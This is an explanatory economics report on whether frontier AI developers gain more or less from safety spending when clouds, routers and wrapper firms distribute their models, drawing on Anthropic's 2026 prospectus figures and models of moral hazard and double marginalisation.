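# Safety investment by frontier AI developers when intermediaries distribute their models

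## Who stands between a model developer and its users?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both offer their own apps to the public, but much of their business reaches users through intermediaries, firms that stand between the developer and the person who uses the model. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for instance, made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

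To keep their models from causing harm, developers pay for training that teaches the models to refuse dangerous requests, and for staff and software that look for misuse. When another firm sells the model, that firm may keep part of the price, receive the complaints or face the lawsuits, any of which can change the developer's return on safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, points out that machine learning researchers have given more attention to methods for reducing AI risk than to the economic incentives that determine whether firms use them.

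### The firms in the chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest public map of business relationships in the AI industry. The researchers started from 36 model providers, ran automated web searches for each month since November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The map links about 9,700 organisations. When the team checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked. The map omits private deals and covers the big developers most densely, so it is better evidence of what kinds of firm exist than of how much business each one handles.

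In this literature, a firm is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs, and the other is "downstream". A firm can be both upstream and downstream of another. Amazon is upstream when it rents computing power to Anthropic and downstream when it sells Claude.

Researchers have drawn up several lists of roles. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names six: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms, and users. Its "intermediaries" are specialists in jobs such as data processing or monitoring who rarely meet end users, a much narrower meaning than the one above. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The list that accompanies MIT's *AI Developer (General-Purpose AI)* includes "affected stakeholders",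 a group that covers third parties who neither buy nor use a model but are harmed by its use.

These lists mostly sort firms by what they contribute to the product, but for a question about incentives, a firm's commercial position matters more. A cloud marketplace is a cloud provider's service that sells access to a developer's model, bills the customer and keeps a fee. A router forwards each request to one of several model providers. A reseller buys access and sells it to others, and some do so without the developer's permission. A downstream firm builds a product on the model or uses the model to serve its own customers. If that product adds little beyond an interface and some instructions, it is a wrapper product.

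### One request, four routes

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Whoever runs the chatbot has usually placed a system prompt before her question, which is a set of standing instructions that define the model's role, tone and limits. Her question can reach the same model by any of four routes, and the usual arrangement for each is as follows.

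| Route | Who holds the user's account | Who sets the instructions | Who sends the bill | Who can switch the service off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace | Cloud provider, for a business customer; the business, for its own users | The business customer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, for that customer; the business, for one user |
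| Router | Router | The router's customer | Router | Router, for one customer; its suppliers, for the whole router |
| Wrapper product | Wrapper firm | Wrapper firm | Wrapper firm bills the user; its supplier bills the firm | Wrapper firm, for one user; its suppliers, for the whole product |

In the developer's own app, a user's question goes from her phone to the developer's servers, and the answer comes straight back. The developer has her email address and her earlier conversations, and it can warn her, restrict her or close her account. An app store may collect the subscription fee, but no other firm is involved.

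The marketplace route mainly serves businesses. Say the woman is a patient, and her hospital has built its chatbot on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The hospital has an AWS account, and its programmers write the system prompt. The patient has no account with AWS or Anthropic. AWS runs Claude on its own systems and tells customers that the model's developer has no access to the accounts where it runs. AWS bills the hospital, keeps its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the hospital is also responsible for whatever its patients type. If automated checks flag a possible breach of the rules, AWS emails the address on the hospital's account, and it may suspend access if the hospital fails to respond or comply.

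Amazon also sells Claude through a service called Claude Platform on AWS. The invoice looks almost the same as Bedrock's, but Anthropic runs the model, while AWS supplies the login, access controls and billing (Anthropic, *Claude Platform on AWS*). AWS charges the same price as Anthropic does directly, and Anthropic processes the customer's data. On Bedrock, AWS processes the data and says that it does not share them with Anthropic. New features reach Claude Platform on AWS the day Anthropic releases them, whereas AWS says it must build them into Bedrock before customers can use them there. Knowing that a model is sold through a cloud therefore doesn't tell us who operates the servers, which is probably more important for safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes the general point that each firm's control over a model depends on how its developer distributes it.

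A router sits further from the developer. Its customer, often a programmer, opens one account, pays one bill and can then call models from many developers. The router sends the customer's question and instructions to a developer or a cloud under its own account and returns the answer, so to the developer, the router is the customer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes users as reaching a model directly, through downstream developers or through "distribution platforms", and a router fits best in the last group. A router makes changing suppliers very easy, because the customer can edit the name of a model or let the router choose.

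A wrapper product can buy its access from the developer, a cloud or a router. Hopkins and colleagues give Character.AI, a chat platform, as an example of a user-facing firm that wraps language models in an accessible tool. Such firms often add their own prompt guidelines or "safe-mode" settings. If our patient asks her question in a wrapper that buys from a router that buys from a cloud, three firms stand between her and the developer, with a separate bill at each link. Each firm can cut off those below it in the chain, but only the wrapper firm can easily cut off the patient alone.

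Many firms get access to a developer's models through an intermediary. For example, Cen and colleagues cite a news report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, according to figures that Williams and colleagues collected.

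Many downstream firms do far more than put an interface on someone else's model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains the underlying model, a second adapts it with further training (fine-tuning), and two hospitals supply the data. None of the four controls the whole product. If the first company updates its model, the app may start to behave differently, and the app's maker may be unable to reverse the change without switching suppliers.

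The developer can still withdraw a model however it reaches users, though this is a blunt measure. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation firm Avantra, gives an example in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and by his account the only way to comply in time was to turn the models off for everyone.

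### What safety spending buys

This report defines safety investment broadly, as spending that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI model's use. Tsoy's economic model covers only the data and training that make an AI model behave better, and it excludes catastrophic risks. Developers also spend their safety budgets on monitoring, investigations and account checks. Each protection that the money buys is a safety feature, and these features operate in three places.

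Some safeguards are trained into the model. A well-trained model will tell a patient that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that she should ask a pharmacist, and it will refuse a request for help with a poison. The developer pays for this training once, and it stays with the model through every distribution channel, but later training can weaken or remove it. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning removed a model's safety training at low cost while largely preserving its abilities, and others in which training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards.

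Other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, operate outside the model. A filter is a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Monitoring looks for patterns over many requests, such as fifty rewordings of the same forbidden request from one account. Whoever operates the servers is best placed to do this work. On Bedrock, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules and the model developer's. It also encourages customers to screen inputs and watch for changes in how people use their applications. A downstream firm that pays for extra protection like this is making a top-up investment.

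The remaining features, which are age checks, spending limits, on-screen warnings, helpline links and bans, belong to the product and the user's account. They need a sign-up page or a screen, so the firm that owns those must add them. That firm also tends to know more about its users. AWS concedes that safety mechanisms on its platform cannot tell malicious intent from a legitimate need, and mentions police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes from a crisis. The hospital that bought the service knows that a nurse wrote an alarming note, but a filter has only the text.

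### Costs that land elsewhere, and work left to others

Two ideas from economics recur in almost every argument about this market. One is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in the price. For example, a household that buys damp wood for its stove saves money and the wood merchant makes a sale, but the neighbours breathe the smoke, and the price of the wood doesn't include the harm to them.

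The AI counterpart of the neighbour is a third party, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam written with a chatbot. Unless a court or a regulator steps in, she alone bears the loss. Developers can also miss out on benefits they create. In Tsoy's model, the developer's safety training helps every firm that uses its AI, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend too little on safety. This theoretical result assumes that accidents cost the downstream firms money but cost the developer nothing directly.

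A party free-rides when it spends less because it expects someone else to do the work. If six households share an icy front path, any of them could salt it and all six would benefit, but the path stays icy if each leaves it to the others. In the hospital's case, the developer may skimp on medical safety training because it expects anyone who builds a medical product to add safeguards, while the hospital assumes that a famous model is already safe. Free-riding needs at least two parties who could do the same job, so it doesn't arise when only one of them can do it, as with an age check on a sign-up page.

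### The question, stated precisely

For a safety feature *k*, let *D(k)* be how much the developer's profit rises, before subtracting the dollar spent, if it spends one more dollar on *k* while selling directly. Let *I(k)* be the same amount when it sells through an intermediary. The question is for which features *I(k)* is larger than *D(k)*, and for which it is smaller.

Either quantity has two main sources. Customers may pay more for a safer model or buy more of it, and the developer may avoid losses from harm, such as refunds, damages and a worse reputation. An intermediary can alter both, and how it does so depends on whether it brings in new customers. If the hospital would have bought from Anthropic anyway, the cloud provider takes a fee from an existing sale. If the hospital would have bought only through its cloud account, the sale is extra, and the same dollar of safety training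 now protects, and may help to sell, a larger volume of use. Anthropic relies on the second case when it tells investors in its prospectus that the clouds' sales networks let it reach customers on a scale that a single company would struggle to match, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

The comparison concerns the next dollar spent on safety, not the developer's total safety budget. A company can spend heavily on safety and still have little reason to spend more. Direct selling is only a point of comparison and does not guarantee enough safety, because both *D(k)* and *I(k)* leave out the pensioner's savings.

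A developer's control over safety may vary by feature. Training is built into the model, so the developer can invest in more of it no matter who sells the model. AWS largely controls monitoring on Bedrock. A developer that wants an age check in another firm's app doesn't control the sign-up page, so it has to persuade, pay or require that firm to add one.

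## How is the money divided along the chain?

Whether selling through an intermediary makes safety spending more or less worthwhile depends partly on how much of each sale the developer keeps. Private companies rarely publish this share, but Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about it when it applied to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, amended it in November and listed on Nasdaq later that month. Reuters had already reported the 2025 figures from a confidential draft.

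### How customers pay

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, which it counts in tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. It also sells fixed-price subscriptions, which start at $20 a month for an individual. In 2025, metered use brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, gives $26.3 billion from metered use (79%) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%) for the first nine months of 2026.

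A patient's question to the hospital chatbot, together with the hospital's instructions, might come to 1,000 tokens and the answer to 300. At the list prices Sacra gives for Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, that exchange costs half a cent, and a million of them cost $5,000.

Under metered pricing, the developer earns money from every exchange, including those it forbids. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to $1.7–2.3 billion. Some of these violations endanger no one, such as reselling access without permission, and the estimate depends on how well Anthropic can see its customers, which intermediaries can obscure. Still, it gives a rough idea of how much revenue strict enforcement would put at risk. Under a subscription, the fee doesn't depend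 on usage, so the developer loses no revenue by blocking a request unless the customer cancels.

### The marketplaces' share

Cloud marketplaces accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Total revenue also grew, from $41 million in 2023 to $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Marketplace sales therefore rose from about $4.5 million in 2023 to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

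The marketplace share of Anthropic's sales has barely moved since 2025, so its other sales have grown almost as fast. This makes it hard to tell how many cloud customers Anthropic would not have gained otherwise. If the clouds were mainly taking over existing customers, we might expect the direct share to shrink, but the share could also be stable because both channels are growing very quickly as more businesses want Claude.

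### Sixteen cents or thirty-five?

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google roughly $351 million in distribution fees in 2025 on about $2.16 billion of sales through their marketplaces, or 16 cents per dollar. At that rate, AWS would keep about $800 of our hospital's $5,000 bill.

The 2026 figures suggest a higher rate. Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and most of the rise came from a $2.7 billion increase in fees to "channel partners". The $3.2 billion also includes ordinary marketing, though some coverage treats all of it as fees. If the clouds received all of the channel fees, they kept about 35 to 36 cents per dollar of marketplace sales, more than twice the 2025 rate. The range is narrow because the entire budget line was only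 $120 million a year earlier, so channel fees in the first half of 2026 were between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion.

One possible explanation is that other firms received part of the money, since Anthropic also sells through software companies and consulting firms. But this can't be the full explanation unless those firms charge far more than the clouds did. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue had come through partners that kept 16 cents of each dollar, their fees would have totalled about $2.65 billion, slightly less than the reported increase. If the clouds still kept 16 cents and other partners handled a quarter of the remaining sales, those partners would have kept about 68 cents of each dollar, which is hard to believe.

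The cloud providers' terms may also have changed between the 2025 estimate and the 2026 fees, since Microsoft signed a cloud computing deal with Anthropic in November 2025 and Amazon signed a new one in April 2026. Or the fee may now pay for more than distribution. If AWS recovers some of the cost of running Claude on Bedrock from its share of the sale, part of the 35 cents is a payment for computing. The 2025 estimate could also be too low, since it is Reuters' own analysis of a draft.

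The public filing confirms the marketplaces' share of revenue and the rise in total partner fees, but the clouds' own rate in 2026 is unconfirmed. Their cut probably rose, or came to cover more services, given how much other partners would have to charge to fill the gap. The 35-cent figure is roughly the most the clouds could have kept, not an estimate of their actual rate.

### What the developer has left

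How much the channel fee matters depends on what it costs to run the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running Claude for all its paying customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic paid more than that in fees to the channel partners that sold Claude.

The following table applies these figures to $100 of sales. It assumes that serving costs are the same on every route.

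| | Sold directly | Through a cloud at the 2025 rate | Through a cloud, if clouds received all channel fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Channel fee | $0 | $16 | $35 |
| Cost of running the model | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Left for the developer | $85 | $69 | $50 |

The amount left over must pay for research, training and staff, and therefore for most safety work. It didn't cover these costs in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million.

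These margins are recent. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had only 12 cents of each dollar left after serving costs, according to Tom's Hardware. With a 16-cent fee, the average marketplace sale would have lost money. The 85 cents may not last. Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between research and customers. It has also had too little capacity to meet demand, which held down serving costs. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for its donation matching programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

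### Why OpenAI's figures look different

If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On some partner sales, OpenAI counts only the portion it keeps, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the client and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself that company, even though AWS holds the account and runs the servers on Bedrock.

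Anthropic includes the clouds' cut in its revenue, which also makes the marketplaces look more important. If it subtracted that cut, the marketplaces' share of revenue for the first half of 2026 would fall from 48% to between 38% and 44%, depending on which fee rate is right.

OpenAI's terms are much less certain. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* states that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider for sales through Azure and books its own cut of about 20 cents per dollar. OpenAI's own IPO filing is confidential, so this analyst's figure is unconfirmed. The figure also may not apply to OpenAI's sales through other clouds.

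If Futurum Group's 20-cent figure is correct, I(k) could be very different for Anthropic and OpenAI, although Futurum calls their cloud sales "economically similar". Anthropic keeps between 64 and 84 cents before serving costs, and even after those costs it would have at least twice as much left as OpenAI. Part of the difference may be that Microsoft pays for the computing on Azure sales and takes more of the commercial risk. Even so, a developer that receives 20 cents from an extra dollar of sales gains less from attracting it than one that receives 50 or 69.

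### Investors, suppliers, sellers and rivals

Besides the channel fee, money also passes between Anthropic and the cloud companies through investment. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google has an option to buy $10 billion worth of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google and Microsoft were also among the business partners in a planned $26 billion private share sale alongside the public offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

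In return, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon's contract runs to April 2036 and averages about $11 billion a year. That is roughly twice what Anthropic would pay all its channel partners in a year at the early 2026 rate, so Amazon probably stands to earn more from supplying Anthropic than from selling Claude.

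Amazon's shares in Anthropic are worth even more. Bloomberg put Amazon's economic stake at roughly 9% before the listing. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that valuation, the stake would be worth around $150 billion, and a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $1.5 billion on paper. At the 2025 fee rate, the three clouds combined would have earned less than that from selling Claude in the first half of 2026. So if a safety failure damaged Anthropic, Amazon would lose money as a shareholder, while a reseller with no stake could switch to another model and lose very little.

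Owning shares in a developer doesn't necessarily give the cloud providers control of it. Anthropic created a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by strategic business partners, according to its prospectus. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board.

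The clouds' bargaining power (the share of a deal's joint gain that one side can get for itself) comes more from their customers and their chips. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so it loses sales when a supplier delivers capacity late. The clouds can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warns that they might favour their own models. Google, for example, sells Claude on the same platform as its own Gemini models. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a cloud has done any of this. Anthropic also has some bargaining power, because it can move work between three clouds and several kinds of chip, although its purchase commitments make leaving any of them expensive.

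### A few large customers

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than 10%, according to Sacra. They paid an average of around $1.7 billion each. Their share seems to be falling. Customers outside the top five generated 79% of revenue in the third quarter, leaving about 21% from the top five. If the same firms made up the group throughout, they supplied roughly 29% in the first half of the year.

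More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, together supplying 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that around 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each.

These figures understate Anthropic's dependence on cloud providers. Three providers handled 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so at least one handled 16% or more. Yet Anthropic reports no customer above 10% for the nine months, almost certainly because it counts the businesses that buy through a cloud provider as its customers, rather than the provider. This is consistent with its accounting. A dispute with one provider could therefore disrupt more revenue than the loss of Anthropic's biggest customer.

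Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, writes that Anthropic must pay for its computing even if demand slows, while its customers can leave at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It had $70.7 billion of purchases and leases due over the next year, according to Observer.

Most of Anthropic's costs are fixed, so when a customer leaves, the company loses nearly all the revenue from that customer and saves only the small cost of running the model for them. Losing a large customer is therefore very expensive, whether the cause is an accident or a safeguard that refuses too many legitimate requests.

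### What downstream firms keep

Much less is known about profits further down the chain. Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, offers Claude to its own customers and agreed to buy $200 million of services from Anthropic. Blocks and Files' *Snowflake leans into Claude with $200M Anthropic spend as growth holds* (2025) reports that Snowflake's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was 72% in the quarter to October 2025.

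We can learn almost nothing from that figure about Snowflake's margin on AI, however, because its AI products were bringing in only about 2% of its revenue, at a rate of $100 million a year. Even if they had earned no gross profit at all, a margin of just 73.5% on everything else would have given the same overall result.

Snowflake also shows how fees can accumulate. It has sold more than $2 billion in a calendar year through AWS's marketplace, so a customer may buy Snowflake through Amazon and then use Claude inside Snowflake. The customer sees one price, and Amazon, Snowflake and Anthropic may each take a share of it.

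Most routers and wrapper firms are private companies that don't publish full accounts. The router OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens it processes but cautions, as Sacra notes, that token counts don't directly correspond to requests, users or spending. Even a published commission wouldn't reveal a router's profit, because the router has costs and may get discounts from suppliers.

A wrapper firm's margin depends heavily on how much its customers use the product. Suppose it charges $20 a month and pays the developer half a cent per exchange, as in the hospital example. A customer who asks 400 questions a month costs it $2 in tokens, while one who asks 4,000 costs it the full $20. The wrapper firm earns most from subscribers who rarely use the product, whereas the developer, which charges by the token, earns most from the heaviest users.

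## Does selling through others weaken the reason to invest in safety?

An intermediary's fee lowers the developer's return on safety spending, but any new customers the intermediary brings in raise that return.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends *x* million dollars on safety training. Customers will pay more for a safer model, so the training adds 20√*x* million dollars to sales. It also prevents 10√*x* million dollars of harm to third parties, such as people targeted by scams. Because of the square roots, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The first $1 million adds $20 million to sales, but raising spending from $100 million to $101 million adds only about $1 million.

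Society as a whole gains 30√*x* and pays *x*. The best level of spending for society is $225 million, where 15/√*x* = 1 and the last dollar spent brings exactly one dollar of benefit. A developer that sells directly and pays nothing for harm to third parties counts only its sales, so it stops at $100 million, where 10/√*x* = 1. Even without an intermediary, the developer spends less than half of what would be best for society.

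If an intermediary keeps a fraction *f* of each sale, the developer's gain falls to 20(1 − *f*)√*x*, so the developer spends 100(1 − *f*)² million dollars. The table uses fees of 16% and 35%, roughly the range for Anthropic's marketplace sales. The last two rows assume the intermediary also doubles the volume of use, which doubles both the sales benefit and the harm prevented.

| Arrangement | Developer's gain | Developer spends | Social optimum | Spending as a share of the optimum |
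|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | 20√*x* | $100m | $225m | 44% |
| 16% fee, same volume | 16.8√*x* | $71m | $225m | 31% |
| 35% fee, same volume | 13√*x* | $42m | $225m | 19% |
| 16% fee, double volume | 33.6√*x* | $282m | $900m | 31% |
| 35% fee, double volume | 26√*x* | $169m | $900m | 19% |

The intermediary's fee doesn't change the socially optimal level of safety spending, because it only moves money from one firm to another. But a 16% fee cuts the developer's safety spending by 29%, because the developer reduces its safety budget until the last dollar spent earns it a dollar after the fee.

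If volume doubles, the developer spends almost three times as much on safety as it would when selling directly, despite the fee. However, the optimum quadruples, so the developer spends only 31% of the optimal amount, compared with 44% for a direct seller. The fee causes that whole decline, because extra volume raises the developer's spending and the optimum in the same proportion.

A larger safety budget also doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose the original volume of use would cause $400 million of harm without any safety training. The direct seller prevents $100 million of it, leaving $300 million. With a 16% fee and twice the use, the potential harm is $800 million, and the developer prevents $336 million, leaving $464 million. Each use is safer, but third parties as a group lose more. If the new customers would otherwise have used a rival's model, some of that harm would have happened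 anyway.

In this example, *I(k)* is larger than *D(k)* whenever the percentage of sales through the intermediary that the developer would otherwise have missed is higher than the percentage fee. That means more than 16% of those sales with a 16% fee, and more than 35% with a 35% fee. Neither threshold seems very high for a large cloud provider, though Anthropic's published figures don't show whether its marketplace sales exceed them.

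App developers such as Spotify and Epic Games have made a similar argument for years, claiming that app stores' high commissions stifle innovation. *Content Quality Provision and Welfare Implications of Digital Platform Commission Fees* agrees that a lower commission directly raises a developer's return on quality, but notes that platforms also benefit from good content. An intermediary that gains from safety might therefore pay for some of it.

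### When two firms share the proceeds

Suppose the cloud provider could make an equally valuable improvement by monitoring for misuse, so that spending *y* million dollars adds 20√*y* million dollars to sales. The two firms' combined profit is again highest when $100 million is spent. But a cloud provider that keeps 16% of sales would spend only about $2.6 million, and even at 35% it would spend about $12 million. This matters for a service like Bedrock, where AWS largely controls the monitoring but most of the revenue goes to Anthropic. Amazon's stake in Anthropic helps a little, since owning 9% of a developer that keeps 84 cents of each dollar of sales adds less than 8 cents to Amazon's interest in that dollar.

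A different split would strengthen one firm's incentive and weaken the other's. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies this problem for any group that produces something together. If nobody can observe how hard each member works, pay can depend only on total output, and no way of dividing the whole output gives every member a reason to make the efficient effort.

At the efficient level of effort, the last dollar either firm spends adds one dollar to their joint output. A firm will spend that dollar only if it gets the whole dollar back. For both firms to behave efficiently, each would have to receive a full dollar for every extra dollar of output, but there is only one dollar to divide between them.

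*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on the theorem, calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules. Border's full proof also rules out contracts with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. If output falls and nobody can tell who slacked, the contract must cut everyone's pay by enough to have deterred each of them. Those cuts add up to more than the lost output, so they can't all happen while the members still share everything they produce.

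The problem disappears if the members don't have to divide all the output among themselves. Border describes a rule that pays each member a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. The bonuses cover each member's effort but total less than the output, so some money is always left over. Someone outside the team has to keep it, or the members would be tempted to share it after a bad year. Holmstrom gives this role to an owner who is separate from the workers. Fines or damages paid to outsiders could have a similar effect, depending on who is liable.

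For AI, the theorem applies best to safety work that the other firm can't check. The developer can open the hospital's chatbot and see whether it shows a helpline link, so a contract can require one. The hospital would find it much harder to tell whether the developer tested its safety training thoroughly. If a patient gets dangerous advice, the hospital can blame the developer's training, and the developer can blame the hospital's instructions.

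### When each firm adds its own margin

The worked example holds the price to customers fixed, but many downstream firms set their own. In theory, two successive firms that each add a profit margin charge customers more than a single firm would. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) recounts that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this idea in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc producers whose metals go into brass. A year later, the American engineer Charles Ellet calculated that splitting a transport route between two companies would raise the toll by a third. Economists usually credit the idea to *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (Spengler, 1950), which gave a numerical example but no formal proof. Spengler wanted to persuade antitrust authorities that a merger between a supplier and its customer can be harmless.

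Suppose a product would attract 100 customers if it were free and loses one customer for every dollar added to the price. With no running costs, a single firm does best by charging $50, which brings in 50 customers and $2,500. If a developer instead sells the model to a wrapper firm that sets the final price, the developer does best by charging the wrapper firm $50 per customer, and the wrapper firm then does best by charging $75. At that price 25 people buy, and the two firms make $1,875 between them. Each firm ignores the sales that the other loses because of its margin. If a cloud provider and a router were also in the chain and each had a monopoly at its stage, the price would reach about $94 and six people would buy.

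Selling through intermediaries reduces safety spending by reducing the number of customers. Safety training costs the same for 25 customers as for 50, but the developer earns less from it when the model has half as many customers.

This argument fits some intermediaries much better than others. AWS charges the same price for Claude Platform on AWS as Anthropic does directly, so it adds no second margin there. A percentage fee changes the developer's best price only slightly. If each customer in the example cost $15 to serve, a 16% fee would raise it from $57.50 to about $59. Routers have little room to add a margin because their customers can easily switch. A wrapper firm with loyal users and few competitors comes closest to Spengler's case.

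Quality may fall as well as volume. Economides (1999), in *Quality choice and vertical integration*, modelled two monopolists that each make one component of a product that is only as good as its weaker part. Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and better quality raises only the firms' fixed costs. He proved that separate firms choose lower quality than a single owner would. In his numerical example, quality is 11% lower, and a third of potential customers buy instead of half. The ratio he derives implies that the price is also about 18.5% higher, although he gives the increase as 16%. Fewer customers buy because each firm adds its own margin, so the two firms earn less from each improvement in quality than a single owner would.

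Zenger (2009), in *Successive Monopolies with Endogenous Quality*, accepts this result for the case that Economides studied but disputes that it holds generally. Zenger, an economist at the European Commission, found three effects of splitting a firm in two:

- High prices leave only the keenest customers. If they also care most about quality, the firms have a reason to raise it.
- A supplier that chooses the quality may keep it low to discourage the retailer from selling the product as a luxury.
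- If quality is a fixed cost, lower sales make it more expensive per unit, so the firms buy less of it.

When the retailer provides the quality and the cost of that quality rises with each unit sold, only the first effect remains, and separate firms provide higher quality than a single firm would. When the supplier provides the quality, the first two effects can cancel exactly, as they do in Zenger's model if demand is linear and all costs rise in proportion to output.

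Safety training is mostly a fixed cost that the developer pays, so all three effects apply and Economides' pessimistic result fits better. A wrapper firm that pays staff to read flagged conversations is closer to Zenger's optimistic case, because its costs grow with use. But in both models, customers can recognise quality and will pay for it, while in practice they often can't recognise safety or won't pay for it.

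### Whose wishes count

The 20√*x* in the worked example is what customers will pay for safety, which may be less than safety is worth to them. Spence (1975) showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that a firm charging everyone the same price can raise it only as far as the marginal customer, the one closest to not buying, will accept. The price therefore doesn't reflect how much other customers value an improvement.

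A hypothetical developer sells its model to two hospitals and eight small clinics. Each hospital would pay up to $100,000 a year for the model, or $140,000 with a feature that catches dangerous drug combinations. Each clinic would pay up to $50,000, or $52,000 with the feature. The developer earns most by charging all ten customers the clinics' price. The feature therefore lets it raise the price by only $2,000, which brings in an extra $20,000 a year. If the feature cost $60,000 a year, the developer wouldn't build it, even though it would be worth $96,000 a year to the ten customers.

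The result reverses if the marginal customer cares more about safety than the others. Suppose the last customer to sign up is a bank that held back only because of safety worries. The developer may then spend more on safety than its existing customers think it is worth.

An intermediary can change who the marginal customer is. If a cloud marketplace brings in hospitals and banks that would buy only from an approved supplier, the developer gains customers who may pay for strong safeguards. If a router brings in programmers who compare models mainly by price, the developer has less reason to add a feature that makes each request slower or more expensive. These predictions follow from Spence's reasoning and depend on which customers each channel attracts.

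Developers can partly solve the problem by charging different prices. The developer in the example could sell the feature separately to the two hospitals for up to $40,000 each. That would cover its cost, but the clinics and their patients would go without the feature.

### Safety that buyers can't see

A customer can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code, but a flaw in its safety training may not appear until years later. If buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will pay both the same price, even though the careful one spends more on safety.

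In economists' standard account, repeat business keeps sellers in such markets honest. A firm with a good reputation earns a profit on its customers every year. If it cuts corners, it saves money once but loses those future profits when customers find out. The firm stays honest as long as the lost profits are worth more than the saving.

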